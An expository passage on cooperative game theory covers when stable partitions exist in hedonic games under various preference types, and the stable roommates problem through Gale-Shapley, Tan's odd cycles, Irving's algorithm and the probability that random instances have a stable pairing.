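The circle of five, where everyone rejects both neighbours, has the same problem. Suppose the five people have enemy-oriented preferences and accept everyone who is not a neighbour. Person 1 accepts 3 and 4, person 2 accepts 4 and 5, and so on. No three people all accept each other, so a core stable partition has two pairs and one person alone. That person can always offer someone in a pair an equally good group:

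| Partition | Who is alone | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| {1,3}, {2,4}, {5} | 5 | {3,5} |
| {3,5}, {2,4}, {1} | 1 | {1,4} |
| {1,4}, {3,5}, {2} | 2 | {2,5} |
| {2,5}, {1,4}, {3} | 3 | {1,3} |
| {1,3}, {2,5}, {4} | 4 | {2,4} |

The last new pair brings back the first partition. In each step, one person gains a friend, another swaps one friend for an equally good one, and a third is left without a partner. The new pair only weakly blocks the partition because the person who swaps is indifferent.

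If the people who swap even slightly preferred their new partners, each new pair would block the partition. The game would then be the round table with people seated in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, next to those they accept, and everyone would prefer the neighbour on the same side. So with the same five rejections, the core is nonempty if people like all their friends equally, but can be empty if they don't.

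In a circle of six, by contrast, the partition into {1,3,5} and {2,4,6} is strictly core stable. A group without enemies has at most three members, so nobody would be better off in another group.

Durand and colleagues found an exact condition for a strictly core stable partition to exist in enemy-oriented games without neutrals. The first list contains everyone who belongs to at least one of the largest sets of people who all accept each other, and k is the size of those sets. These people are then removed, and the next list is made the same way from those who remain, with its own k, until no one is left. A strictly core stable partition exists if and only if the people on each list can be divided into groups of exactly k people for that list, with no enemies in any group.

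People on the list for size k can be in a group of k without making anyone else in it worse off. If they are in a smaller group, they can form a weakly blocking group. In the example with two rivals, all three people are on the list for pairs, but three people can't be divided into pairs. The same is true of the circle of five.

An even number of people on the list for pairs can't always be split into pairs. If three rivals all want the same partner and reject each other, all four are on the list, but only one rival can be in a pair. In the earlier example with six people, 1, 2 and 3 are on the list for groups of three and can form one. Persons 4, 5 and 6 are on the list for pairs, but 4 and 6 are rivals for 5, so there is no strictly core stable partition.

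### The effect of neutrals

Under friend-oriented preferences, a core stable partition still exists if people can be neutral toward each other, but a strictly core stable one may not. Ota and colleagues show this with three people. As before, 1 and 3 both accept 2 and reject each other, but 2 is now neutral toward both.

Of the five partitions, all except {1,3}, {2} are core stable. Agent 2 is indifferent between all groups, so neither 1 nor 3 can form a blocking group with 2. Weak blocking only requires that 2 not lose anything, so {1,2} or {2,3} weakly blocks each of these four partitions. For example, {1,2} weakly blocks the group of three because it frees 1 from an enemy and leaves 2 no worse off. The three stayed together in the earlier case, where 2 accepted both rivals, because 2 would have lost a friend by leaving with only one of them.

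The proof for friend-oriented preferences shows why the core is still nonempty. We again form groups from chains of friendship and look at the last group, C, that contributes members to a new group. If some members of C stay behind, someone who leaves still loses a friend and gains none. If all of C leaves and others join, the newcomers may now be neutrals instead of enemies. The members of C are then as well off as before, so the new group may weakly block the partition but can't block it.

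The guarantee of a core stable partition relies on neutrals having no effect on how people rank groups. Ota, Barrot and colleagues found in *Hedonic games considering agents sociality* that even a very slight preference for groups with more neutrals removes this guarantee.

Under enemy-oriented preferences, neutrals can make the core empty even if people are completely indifferent to them. Ota and colleagues give an example with fifteen people, whom we can picture as five households of three at a round table. Members of the same household are all friends. They reject everyone in the two households that are not adjacent to theirs. They accept all three members of the next household, but only two members of the previous one, and are neutral toward its third member.

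If two neighbouring households form a group, each member of the first has five friends in it, two at home and three in the other household. Each member of the second has four, two at home and two in the other household. So every household prefers the next household to the previous one.

Three households can't be together, because at least two of them would reject each other. Ota and colleagues show that households don't split up in a core stable partition, and two neighbouring households would not both stay alone. That leaves two pairs and one household alone. Suppose household 1 is alone, 2 is with 3, and 4 is with 5. Households 5 and 1 can then form a blocking group, because the members of 5 go from four friends to five and the members of 1 go from two to four.

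Everyone in this game likes all their friends equally. But two households of the same size can contain different numbers of friends, with neutrals filling the remaining places, and this creates a cycle of rankings among households. Without neutrals, a person is indifferent between any two groups of the same size that include them and none of their enemies, so such a cycle can't arise.

The table shows which partitions are certain to exist:

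| Preferences | Core stable partition | Strictly core stable partition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | always | not always |
| Enemy-oriented, no neutrals | always | not always |
| Enemy-oriented, with neutrals | not always | not always |
| Friend-oriented, no neutrals | always | always |
| Friend-oriented, with neutrals | always | not always |

### Top responsiveness

Both theorems of Dimitrov and colleagues are special cases of more general results that don't require people to sort each other into friends and enemies. José Alcalde and Pablo Revilla published the first of these general results in 2004. They had in mind research teams, where people value colleagues who complement them.

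Suppose that in any group a person could belong to, exactly one subgroup containing that person is their favourite. Their preferences are top responsive if they prefer groups with better favourite subgroups and, when two groups have the same favourite subgroup and one group contains the other, they prefer the smaller group.

Friend-oriented preferences without neutrals are top responsive. A person's favourite part of a group is that person and all their friends in it, and everyone else makes the group worse. The preferences of an optimist, who judges a group by its best member, are also top responsive if the optimist ranks no two people equally. The favourite part is then the optimist and that best member.

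Aziz and Brandl describe a method for finding a stable partition, which Dimitrov and Sung simplified from Alcalde and Revilla's:

1. For each person, find their favourite part of the set of all remaining people.
2. Draw an arrow from each person to the others in their favourite part.
3. For each person, find everyone they can reach by following the arrows. Choose a person for whom this set, including the person, is as small as possible.
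4. Make that set a group, remove its members, and repeat.

Dimitrov and Sung proved in 2007 that the result is always strictly core stable. For friend-oriented preferences, the arrows are the friendships, and the method finds the same groups as before.

It also works for optimists whose rankings form the three-person cycle. The arrows lead from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, so all three form a group. Everyone is with their favourite, and an extra member matters less to an optimist than losing that favourite. If everyone instead likes the group of three least, the core is empty for the same ranking of partners, but those preferences are not top responsive. Person 1's favourite part of the group of three is {1,2}, which 1 prefers to {1,3}, so top responsiveness would require 1 to prefer the group of three to {1,3}.

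Klaus and colleagues broaden friend-oriented preferences in a different way. Suppose person 1 likes 2 slightly more than 3 and rejects 4. Person 1 might still prefer {1,3} to {1,2,4}, because 4 makes the second group less pleasant. This is friend-oriented in their sense, since both groups contain one friend. But it is not top responsive, because person 1's favourite part of {1,2,4} is {1,2}, which person 1 prefers to {1,3}. A strictly core stable partition exists under either kind of preferences.

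### Bottom responsiveness

In 2010, Suzuki and Sung introduced the corresponding condition for pessimists, called "bottom refuseness". It compares groups by their worst parts instead of their favourite parts. A person's worst part of a group is the part containing that person that they would like least as a group of its own. Several parts may tie for worst.

Preferences are bottom responsive if they meet two conditions. First, if every worst part of one group is better than every worst part of another, the first group is better. Second, if two groups share a worst part, the larger group is at least as good as the smaller, and the two are equally good if they are the same size.

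Enemy-oriented preferences without neutrals meet both conditions. For each person, the worst part of a group is that person and all their enemies in it. Fewer enemies make the worst part better, and if two groups contain the same enemies, the larger one contains more friends.

Suzuki and Sung proved that a core stable partition always exists under bottom responsiveness, for much the same reason as under enemy-oriented preferences. A group is safe if no member has a part of it that they would like less than being alone. Being alone is then a worst part of the group for every member, so people find larger safe groups at least as good as smaller ones. We can build the partition by removing a largest safe group, then a largest safe group of the remaining people, and so on. Every unsafe group has a member who likes some part of it less than being alone, and that member would not leave a safe group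 to join it. A blocking group would therefore have to be safe and larger than its members' current groups, but the procedure would have chosen such a group earlier.

Aziz and Brandl show that some partition in these games withstands moves by several people at once, even into existing groups. In any such move, at least one mover wouldn't gain or someone in a group the movers join would be worse off. The example with two rivals shows that this result doesn't extend to strict core stability.

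Neutrals violate both conditions. Top responsiveness requires a unique favourite part, but adding a neutral to a favourite part gives another that is equally good. Bottom responsiveness requires groups of the same size to be equally good if they share a worst part. At the table of five households, two groups of six can both be free of enemies, one with five friends and the other with four. Being alone is a worst part of both groups, but the one with five friends is better. The original round table violates bottom responsiveness even without neutrals, because a pair with the left neighbour is better than a pair with the right one.

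## Stable roommates and odd cycles

A hedonic game has a nonempty core exactly when it is pivotally balanced, but this is hard to check. There is an easy check if groups can have at most two members, because a stable division then exists exactly when people's rankings don't contain a certain kind of cycle with an odd number of members.

### Lists of acceptable partners

In the stable roommates problem, each person lists acceptable partners in order of preference. We assume for now that the lists have no ties. A pairing consists of pairs of people who accept each other and possibly some single people.

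Two people block a pairing if they accept each other and each is single or prefers the other to their current partner. A pairing is stable if no two people block it.

Klaus (2013) notes in *Consistency and its Converse for Roommate Markets* that the core of this game is the set of stable pairings. Core stability and strict core stability are the same here because, without ties in preferences, anyone who changes partners is either better or worse off.

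Gale and Shapley (1962), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, introduced the problem with an even number of boys who all have to share a room with someone. They gave four boys as an example. With numbers for names, the lists are as follows, best first:

| Person | List |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2 and 3 in any order |

There are three ways to form two pairs. If people may also stay single, there are six ways to form one pair and one way to form none. All ten pairings are unstable:

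| Pairing | Blocking pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1,4}, {2,3} | {1,3} | 1 prefers 3 to 4, and 3 prefers 1 to 2 |
| {2,4}, {1,3} | {1,2} | 2 prefers 1 to 4, and 1 prefers 2 to 3 |
| {3,4}, {1,2} | {2,3} | 3 prefers 2 to 4, and 2 prefers 3 to 1 |
| One pair and two single people | the two single people | everyone prefers any partner to being single |
| Everyone single | any pair | everyone prefers any partner to being single |

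Whoever shares with 4 wants to leave and is the first choice of one of the other two. Persons 1, 2 and 3 form the three-person cycle of rankings, which has an empty core even without 4. Nobody in Gale and Shapley's example rejects anybody, and they needed a fourth person only because everyone had to have a roommate.

### Pairing people from two sides

Gale and Shapley also proved that a stable pairing always exists if there are two sides, such as men and women, and people accept only partners from the other side. One can find it as follows:

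1. Each man proposes to the first woman on his list.
2. Each woman keeps the best acceptable proposal she has received so far, without committing herself, and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every man either has a proposal that a woman is keeping or has run out of women to ask. Each woman then accepts the proposal she has kept.

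Suppose a man would rather be with some woman than with his partner. He must have proposed to her earlier, and she rejected him, either because she finds him unacceptable or because she had a better proposal. A woman only replaces a proposal with a better one, so she still prefers her partner to him. The two therefore don't block the pairing.

This procedure doesn't work for roommates because the same people make and receive proposals. In the three-person cycle of rankings, 1 proposes to 2, 2 proposes to 3, and 3 proposes to 1. Everyone keeps the only proposal they receive, so the procedure stops. But the proposals don't form pairs, because person 1 has proposed to 2 while holding a proposal from 3.

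A cycle of rankings can also occur between two sides, but it is harmless there. In another example from Gale and Shapley, three men (α, β and γ) and three women (A, B and C) have these lists:

| Man | List | Woman | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | A, B, C | A | β, γ, α |
| β | B, C, A | B | γ, α, β |
| γ | C, A, B | C | α, β, γ |

The first choices form a cycle of six, from α to A to β to B to γ to C and back to α, so nobody is the first choice of their own first choice. Three pairings are still stable. One gives every man his first choice, one gives every woman hers, and one gives everyone their second choice. The first is stable even though every woman has her last choice, because the men she would prefer are all with their first choices.

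### Odd and even circles

When people are split into two sides, any circle in which neighbours accept each other alternates between the sides, so it has an even number of members. Aziz and Brandl's circle of four shows why this matters. Everyone in it accepts only their two neighbours and prefers the next person to the previous one.

This circle has two stable pairings. In {1,2}, {3,4}, persons 1 and 3 are paired with their favourites, and in {2,3}, {4,1}, persons 2 and 4 are. In both pairings, people who have their favourites alternate around the circle with people who don't.

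A stable pairing must alternate in this way in a circle of any size:

- Two neighbours can't both have their favourites. If 1 is with 2, then 2 is not with 3.
- Two neighbours can't both be without their favourites. If 1 is not with 2, and 2 is not with 3, then 2 must be single. Persons 1 and 2 then block the pairing, because 1 likes 2 best and 2 would rather be with 1 than single.

Strict alternation is possible only if the number of people is even. For the same reason, an odd circle of people who reject their neighbours can't be split into two groups without conflict. In that case, a line between two people meant that at least one rejected the other, whereas here the neighbours accept each other.

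People in an odd circle may accept outsiders, but there is still no stable pairing as long as everyone ranks the next person first and the previous person second. Because the circle is odd, at least one person has no partner in it. The previous person likes that one best, so the two would rather be with each other. Mertens (2005), in *Random Stable Matchings*, calls such a circle exclusive because its members all prefer to stay among themselves.

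Abeledo and Isaak, in *A Characterization of Graphs which Assure the Existence of Stable Matchings*, use this to show which patterns of acceptance guarantee a stable pairing. They draw a line between any two people who accept each other. If the drawing contains no odd circle, the people can be divided into two sides so that every line runs from one side to the other, and the procedure of Gale and Shapley finds a stable pairing. If it contains an odd circle, its members could rank each other in a way that makes the circle exclusive. A stable pairing therefore exists for every set of rankings if and only if there is no odd circle of mutual acceptance.

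For most rankings, however, an odd circle of acceptance doesn't prevent stability. Suppose five people each accept only their two neighbours. There are 32 ways for them to rank those neighbours, and Mertens points out that there is no stable pairing only if all five prefer the neighbour on the same side, which happens in two of the 32 cases. In the other 30, at least two neighbours are each other's first choice. They can form a pair, and the remaining three are in a row, which contains no circle.

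### Tan's theorem

When everyone ranks everyone else, there are many odd circles of acceptance, and we need to know which of them matter. Irving (1985), in *An Efficient Algorithm for the "Stable Roommates" Problem*, gives this example with six people:

| Person | List |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 4, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 1, 6, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 2, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 2, 3, 6, 1 |
| 5 | 6, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 6 | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 |

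The first choices form two circles of three. Person 1 most wants 2, 2 most wants 3, and 3 most wants 1, and the same pattern holds for 4, 5 and 6. Both circles include someone who prefers an outsider to a fellow member. For example, 1 prefers both 6 and 4 to 3. There is still no stable pairing, because the outsiders who could draw someone away from a circle aren't interested in that person. Person 6 prefers 5 to 1, and person 4 ranks 1 last.

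Tan (1991), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of a Complete Stable Matching*, made this idea precise. Tan arranges all the people in cycles, so that each person has a next person and a previous person. In a cycle of two, both are the person's partner. Someone in a cycle of one is single. Glitzner and Manlove (2025), in *Perspectives on Unsolvability in the Roommates Problem*, state Tan's two conditions in a compact form:

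1. Everyone likes the next person in their cycle at least as much as the previous one.
2. No two people both prefer each other to the previous person in their own cycle.

People in cycles of three or more must therefore strictly prefer the next person to the previous one, and they must accept both. People in cycles of one prefer anyone they accept to being alone. Tan calls an arrangement that meets both conditions a stable partition, but it doesn't divide people into groups as the partitions in earlier sections do. A cycle only records whom each person would like as a roommate and whom they could fall back on, so people in a cycle of three don't share a room.

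In Irving's example, the two cycles of three meet both conditions. In the example from Gale and Shapley, persons 1, 2 and 3 form one cycle and person 4 is in a cycle of one. Person 4 would rather be with any of the others, but each of them prefers the previous person in their cycle to 4.

The second condition can fail when the first holds. Suppose four people in a circle accept everyone, and each likes the next person best, the person opposite second and the previous person least. The cycle of all four meets the first condition, but it fails the second because 1 and 3 prefer each other to the people before them. If we split this cycle into {1,2} and {3,4}, then 2 and 4 block the pairing. The stable pairing is {1,3}, {2,4}, which doesn't come from splitting the cycle into neighbouring pairs.

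Tan proved the following:

- At least one such arrangement always exists.
- All such arrangements for the same lists contain exactly the same odd cycles, with the same people in the same order.
- Any even cycle of four or more can be split into pairs, and the result still meets both conditions.
- A stable pairing exists if and only if there is no odd cycle of three or more.

Tan's version of the last point also rules out cycles of one person, because it concerns stable pairings in which nobody is single. Glitzner and Manlove give the version that allows people to be single.

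An even cycle can be split into pairs by matching each person with either the next or the previous person, as in the circle of four. Everyone then gets a partner at least as good as their previous person, so two people who blocked the pairing would both have to prefer each other to their previous persons. The second condition rules this out. If there are no odd cycles of three or more, splitting every even cycle this way gives a stable pairing.

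It takes a little more work to show that an odd cycle of three or more rules out a stable pairing, because people left over from different cycles might be able to pair up with each other. Tan proves this by counting people, starting from the assumption that a stable pairing exists despite the odd cycle. People are winners if they prefer their partner in that pairing to the previous person in their cycle, and losers if they don't, except that anyone from a cycle of one or two whose situation is unchanged is neither.

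- Every winner's partner is a loser. If both were winners, they would prefer each other to their previous persons, contrary to the second condition. There are therefore at least as many losers as winners.
- Two neighbours in a cycle can't both be losers, because they would block the pairing. An odd cycle of three or more therefore contains more winners than losers, and no other cycle contains more losers than winners. Altogether, there are more winners than losers.

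These two conclusions contradict each other, so there is no stable pairing.

In Irving's example, we can try the pairing {1,2}, {4,5} and {3,6}, where 3 and 6 are left over from the two circles. Person 3 is a winner, because 3 prefers 6 to 2. Person 6 is a loser, because 6 likes 3 least, and person 5 is a loser, because 5 is with the previous person, 4. So 5 and 6 block the pairing. If we pair other leftover people from the two circles, at least one of them will again be a loser and, together with the previous person in their circle, will block the pairing.

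Tan recommends this as a way to convince someone who knows only the definition of the problem. One can show them an arrangement with an odd cycle and go through the short argument without explaining how anyone found the arrangement.

*Stable matchings and stable partitions* (Tan, 1991) gives a simpler proof that every stable partition of a given problem has the same odd cycles. The proof compares two partitions by counting winners and losers in much the same way. Since a cycle of one is also odd, anyone who is single in one stable pairing is single in all of them. Tan also derives the result for two-sided matching, because a cycle that alternates between men and women has an even number of members unless it consists of one person.

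### Irving's algorithm

Tan's theorem doesn't by itself explain how to find the cycles. The mathematician Donald Knuth had asked for an efficient way to find a stable pairing, and suggested that the problem might be NP-complete. Irving showed that there is an efficient way. The algorithm repeatedly removes names from people's lists until each person has one name left or someone's list is empty. Irving illustrates it with six people who do have a stable pairing:

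| Person | Original list | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 6, 2, 5, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 5, 1, 4 | 3, 5, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 1, 6, 2 | 5, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 2, 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 3, 6, 1 | 4, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

**First phase.** People make proposals much as in the procedure for two sides, but everyone both makes and receives them:

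- 1 proposes to 4, and 2 proposes to 6. Both proposals are the first to arrive, so 4 and 6 keep them.
- 3 proposes to 4, who prefers 1 and refuses. Then 3 proposes to 5, who keeps the proposal.
- 4 proposes to 2, who keeps the proposal.
- 5 proposes to 4, who prefers 5 to 1 and rejects 1.
- 1 proposes to 6, who prefers 1 to 2 and rejects 2.
- 2 proposes to 3, who keeps the proposal.
- 6 proposes to 5, who prefers 3 and refuses. Then 6 proposes to 1, who keeps the proposal.

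Everyone now has a proposal. For example, 5 has one from 3, who can't do better than 5. Any pairing that gave 5 someone worse than 3 would be blocked by 3 and 5, so it wouldn't be stable. We can therefore remove 6 and 1 from 5's list, and remove 5 from theirs. Doing the same for everyone gives the lists in the third column of the table.

Irving proves that two people can't be together in any stable pairing if one has rejected the other. Suppose this were false, and let y's rejection of x be the first rejection between two people who are together in some stable pairing. Person y rejected x for z, whom y prefers. In that stable pairing, z must have a partner whom z prefers to y, since otherwise y and z would block it. But that partner must have rejected z before z proposed to y, so y's rejection of x was not the first such rejection.

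When the second phase begins, some lists still have more than one name. Person 3's second choice is now 2, who is 4's first choice. Person 4's second choice is 5, who is 3's first choice. Irving calls this an all-or-nothing cycle, because in any stable pairing that the lists still allow, either both 3 and 4 get their first remaining choices or neither does. The algorithm makes 5 reject 3 and 2 reject 4. Person 3 then proposes to 2, and 4 proposes to 5. This leaves one name on each list, and the result is {1,6}, {2,3}, {4,5}.

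These rejections are safe. If a stable pairing gave 3 and 4 their first remaining choices, we could give them their second choices instead and it would still be stable. Only 3 and 4 would be worse off, and anyone they would rather be with would prefer their own partner, including 5 and 2, who both gain from the change. In this example, {3,5} and {2,4} can't both be in a stable pairing anyway, because 2 and 5 prefer each other to those partners.

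To find an all-or-nothing cycle, we start with anyone who has at least two names left on their list. We go to that person's second choice, then to the last name on the second choice's list, then to that person's second choice, and so on. Starting with 2, we go to 5, 3, 2, 4, 5, and then 3 again. Between the two visits to 3, we looked up the second choices of 3 and 4, so they form the cycle. Larger problems may need several rounds. For n people, the whole algorithm takes a number of steps at most proportional to n², which is also roughly the total number of names on their lists.

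Odd and even circles also differ in the second phase. In the circle of four, where everyone prefers the next person, 1 and 3 form an all-or-nothing cycle. If their first choices reject them, the pairing {1,4}, {2,3} remains, which is one of the two stable pairings. In a circle of three, all three people are in the same all-or-nothing cycle. If their first choices all reject them, each person also loses the one who proposed to them, so all the lists are empty.

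In Irving's example without a stable pairing, the first phase of Irving's algorithm reduces the lists of people 1, 2 and 3 to "2, 3", "3, 1" and "1, 2", and the lists of people 4, 5 and 6 to "5, 6", "6, 4" and "4, 5". The second phase would then empty the lists of 1, 2 and 3, so the algorithm stops and reports that there is no stable pairing.

Tan changed the algorithm so that it continues when a round would empty someone's list. It leaves the lists in that cycle alone, records the people in it as an odd cycle, and goes on with everyone else. Anyone whose list is empty at the end of the first phase is in a cycle of one. The procedure always finishes, and Tan used this fact to prove that an arrangement of this kind always exists.

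### Odd rings and ties

The absence of odd rings is a simpler condition that guarantees a stable pairing but is not necessary for one. A ring is a circle of at least three people, each of whom prefers the next person to the previous one and the previous one to being single. It is odd if it has an odd number of members. This definition uses Tan's first condition without the second, so any odd cycle of three or more in Tan's sense is an odd ring. If there are no odd rings, there are no such cycles, so a stable pairing must exist.

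*Random Paths to Stability in the Roommate Problem* (Diamantoudi, Miyagawa and Xue, 2002) repeats a four-person example from Chung that has both an odd ring and a stable pairing. Person 1 accepts only 2. In order of preference, person 2 accepts 1, 3 and 4, person 3 accepts 4 and 2, and person 4 accepts 2 and 3. Persons 2, 3 and 4 form an odd ring, but the pairing {1,2}, {3,4} is stable because 1 and 2 like each other best, and once 2 has left the ring, 3 and 4 can stay together.

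The ring condition also applies to rankings with ties, whereas Tan's theorem assumes there are none. *On the existence of stable roommate matchings* (Chung, 2000) proves that a stable pairing exists if there are no odd rings, even when people may be indifferent between partners. With ties, two people block a pairing only if both would be strictly better off together.

A tie can make an unstable problem stable. Suppose person 1 in the three-person cycle of rankings likes 2 and 3 equally. Then {1,3} is stable. Person 3 is with their favourite, and 2, who is left alone, would like to be with 1, but 1 has no reason to change. The pairing is not strictly core stable, because 1 switching from 3 to 2 would help 2 without hurting 1.

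*When do stable roommate matchings exist?* (Gudmundsson, 2014) compares several conditions that guarantee a stable pairing, including some that allow ties. A related assumption is that any two people give each other the same number. As we saw, this rules out a cycle of rankings among three pairs, and it rules out larger cycles for the same reason.

Chung also studied what happens when randomly chosen blocking pairs form one after another, leaving their former partners single. This process reaches a stable pairing with probability one if there are no odd rings. Diamantoudi and colleagues showed that, when there are no ties, it does so whenever a stable pairing exists.

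Ties can prevent this. Suppose person 1 in the four-person example is indifferent between 2 and being single. The only stable pairing is still {1,2}, {3,4}. But if 1 starts out single, 1 gains nothing by forming a pair, and the other three keep changing partners.

Even without ties, allowing larger groups can prevent people from reaching a stable outcome. Diamantoudi and colleagues use the version of the three-person cycle in which everyone ranks the group of three between their two possible pairs. The group of three is core stable, but people who start in a pair never reach it. From {1,2}, the only blocking group is {2,3}; from {2,3}, it is {1,3}; and from {1,3}, it is {1,2} again.

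### How a new rejection changes the outcome

If two people start to reject each other, they can no longer form a pair. It makes no difference whether one or both of them do the rejecting. This can destroy stability or restore it, as four people, a, b, c and d, show. Their lists at the start are in the second column:

| Person | At the start | After a and d reject each other | After a and b also reject each other |
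|---|---|---|---|
| a | d, b, c | b, c | c |
| b | c, a, d | c, a, d | c, d |
| c | a, b, d | a, b, d | a, b, d |
| d | a, b, c | b, c | b, c |
| Stable pairing | {a,d}, {b,c} | none | {a,c}, {b,d} |

The lists are the same as in Gale and Shapley's example, except that a ranks d first instead of last. Persons a, b and c form an odd ring, since a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. But a and d are each other's first choice, so they form a pair. This leaves b to pair with c, who is b's first choice. In Tan's arrangement, each of these pairs is a cycle of two.

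When a and d reject each other, nothing draws a out of the ring any more. Now a, b and c form a cycle of three in Tan's sense, and d is in a cycle of one, because b and c both like d least. No pairing is stable:

- In {a,b}, {c,d}, persons b and c prefer each other to their partners.
- In {a,c}, {b,d}, the same is true of a and b.
- If b and c are together and the other two are single, c prefers a to b, and a would rather be with c than single.
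- Any other pairing leaves two people single who accept each other.

When a and b also reject each other, the cycle of three loses one of its links. Person a now accepts only c, who likes a best, so a and c form a pair. Persons b and d can then stay together. Person b would prefer c, but c prefers a. Persons b, c and d still all accept each other, so they form an odd circle of acceptance, but it is not a ring because b and c like each other best of the three.

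Tan's theorem shows which new rejections can affect whether a stable pairing exists. If two people who are not next to each other in one of Tan's arrangements start to reject each other, the arrangement still meets both conditions and has the same odd cycles. A stable pairing therefore exists afterwards exactly when one existed before. In the example, a and d were partners when they rejected each other, and a and b were neighbours in the cycle of three. If a and b had rejected each other at the start, when each had another partner, {a,d}, {b,c} would have remained stable.

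Enough rejections can always restore stability. Abeledo and Isaak proved that a stable pairing exists for any rankings once no odd cycle of mutual acceptance is left.

In the one-way circle of three, 1 accepts only 2, 2 accepts only 3, and 3 accepts only 1. No two people accept each other, so nobody can be paired, and leaving everyone unpaired is stable. In Tan's arrangement, each person is in a cycle of one.

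Stability fails only when all three rejections are removed. Suppose person 2 begins to accept 1 but still prefers 3. Then {1,2} is stable, because 3 still rejects 2. If 3 also begins to accept 2 but still prefers 1, then {2,3} is stable, because 1 still rejects 3. If 1 then accepts 3 as a second choice, the rankings form the cycle, and no pairing is stable.

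## How often roommates problems have no solution

A roommates problem has a stable pairing unless Tan's arrangement contains an odd cycle of three or more people. To find out how often that happens, researchers usually assume that each person ranks everyone else, with all rankings equally likely and independent of other people's.

With three people, each person has two possible rankings of the others, which makes eight combinations. In two of these, the rankings form a cycle, one in each direction, so a stable pairing exists in the other six, or 75%. Four people have 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. No stable pairing exists only when, as in Gale and Shapley's example, three people form a cycle and all rank the fourth last. This happens in 48 combinations, because there are four choices for the fourth person, two directions for the cycle and six possible rankings for the fourth person. The chance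 of a stable pairing is therefore 26/27, or about 96.30%.

Mertens (2015), in *Small random instances of the stable roommates problem*, calculated the exact chance that a random roommates problem has a solution, for groups of up to twelve people. The calculation for twelve took a computer about two weeks.

| Even number of people | Chance of a stable pairing | Odd number of people | Chance of a stable pairing |
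|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.30% | 3 | 75.00% |
| 6 | 93.33% | 5 | 58.96% |
| 8 | 91.00% | 7 | 47.54% |
| 10 | 89.13% | 9 | 39.00% |
| 12 | 87.55% | 11 | 32.39% |

A stable pairing is much less likely when the number of people is odd, because one person has to stay single. That person would rather be with anyone than alone, so the pairing is stable only if everyone else prefers their partner to the single person.

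### The question of Gusfield and Irving

In 1989 Dan Gusfield and Robert Irving asked whether the chance that a random roommates problem has a stable pairing falls to zero as the number of people grows, or levels off above zero. They expected it to fall to zero, but it falls so slowly that simulations couldn't settle the question. Boris Pittel and Irving found stable pairings in about 64% of random problems with 100 people and 33% of those with 2,000. In 1994 they also proved that the chance is at most about 82% for large numbers of people, which was the best upper bound for three decades.

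In simulations with up to 20,000 people, Mertens found a pattern that suggested this formula for an even number n:

chance of a stable pairing ≈ e√(2/π) · n^(−1/4) ≈ 2.17 · n^(−1/4)

The exponent fits the data well, but the formula is still a conjecture. In January 2026, Chin and Michelen gave the first proof that the chance of a solution falls to zero, in *The Random Stable Roommates Problem Typically Has No Solution*. They showed that the chance is at most n^(−1/17) when n is even and large enough. Pittel proved in 1993 that it can't fall faster than n^(−1/2), apart from a constant factor.

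These exponents are far apart in practice:

| Result for even n | Formula | Growth in n that halves it | Value for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound (Chin and Michelen) | n^(−1/17) | 131,072 times | 44% |
| Conjecture (Mertens) | 2.17 · n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 7% |
| Lower bound (Pittel) | 5.06 · n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 0.5% |

The last column only illustrates the gap, because the proofs apply to "sufficiently large" n and a million may not be large enough. There is no proof yet for odd n, but simulations suggest that the probability of a solution falls much faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

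### Why the chance falls to zero

The proof combines two results. Pittel had shown that the average number of stable pairings, taken over all possible rankings, approaches √e, or about 1.65, as n grows. Chin and Michelen show that if a large problem has one stable pairing, it usually has many. Suppose every problem with a stable pairing had at least 100. Then at most 1.65% of problems could have one, since otherwise the average would be above 1.65. In the proof, a number that grows like a small power of n replaces 100, so the chance that a problem has a stable pairing must shrink as n grows.

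The other stable pairings come from circles of people changing partners. For example, the circle of four has two stable pairings, {1,2}, {3,4} and {2,3}, {4,1}, and switching between them changes everyone's partner. For a stable pairing in a large random problem, the average number of alternative stable pairings that change the partners of four people is about 1/2. The average is about 1/3 for six people, 1/4 for eight, and so on. The sum of these averages grows without limit as n increases, but only as fast as the logarithm of n.

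These circles usually have no members in common, and switching any selection of them usually leaves the pairing stable. Ten separate circles, for example, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stable pairings. Since the number of circles grows like the logarithm of n, the number of stable pairings grows like a power of n.

In an earlier paper, *On Random Stable Partitions*, Pittel (2018) looked for odd cycles directly and showed that the average number of Tan's arrangements with odd cycles grows like n^(1/4). This doesn't prove that most problems have odd cycles, because a few problems with very many such arrangements could account for the average, and the variation between problems was too large to rule that out.

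In simulations by Glitzner and Manlove, the average number of stable pairings among random problems that had at least one grew slowly with the number of people, from 1.42 for ten people to 2.56 for 100 and 3.58 for 500. If the average over all problems with 500 people, including those with no stable pairing, is about 1.65, then about 1.65/3.58 = 46% of them have a stable pairing. Mertens's formula gives the same percentage.

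### Rankings that are not random

People's rankings are rarely independent of each other, so Glitzner and Manlove compared seven ways of generating them. They created 7,000 problems of each type for every number of people from 2 to 201 and for six larger numbers up to 501. They also created 3,000 problems each for 5,000 and 5,001 people. In every problem, each person ranks everyone else.

| How people rank each other | Stable pairing with 5,000 people | Stable pairing with 5,001 people |
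|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.63% | none found |
| Own camp first, at random within each of two camps | 10.03% | none found |
| By similarity in two traits, with personal weights | none found | none found |
| By distance, with random errors | none found | none found |
| By distance | always | always |
| Each pair give each other the same rank | always | not possible |
| Each pair give each other opposite ranks | always | never |

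The results in the last three rows are proven. If people stand in a field and prefer whoever is nearer, repeatedly matching and removing the closest pair gives a stable pairing, because distance provides a common ranking of pairs. If the number of people is odd, the last person stays single, since everyone they would like to join already has a nearer partner.

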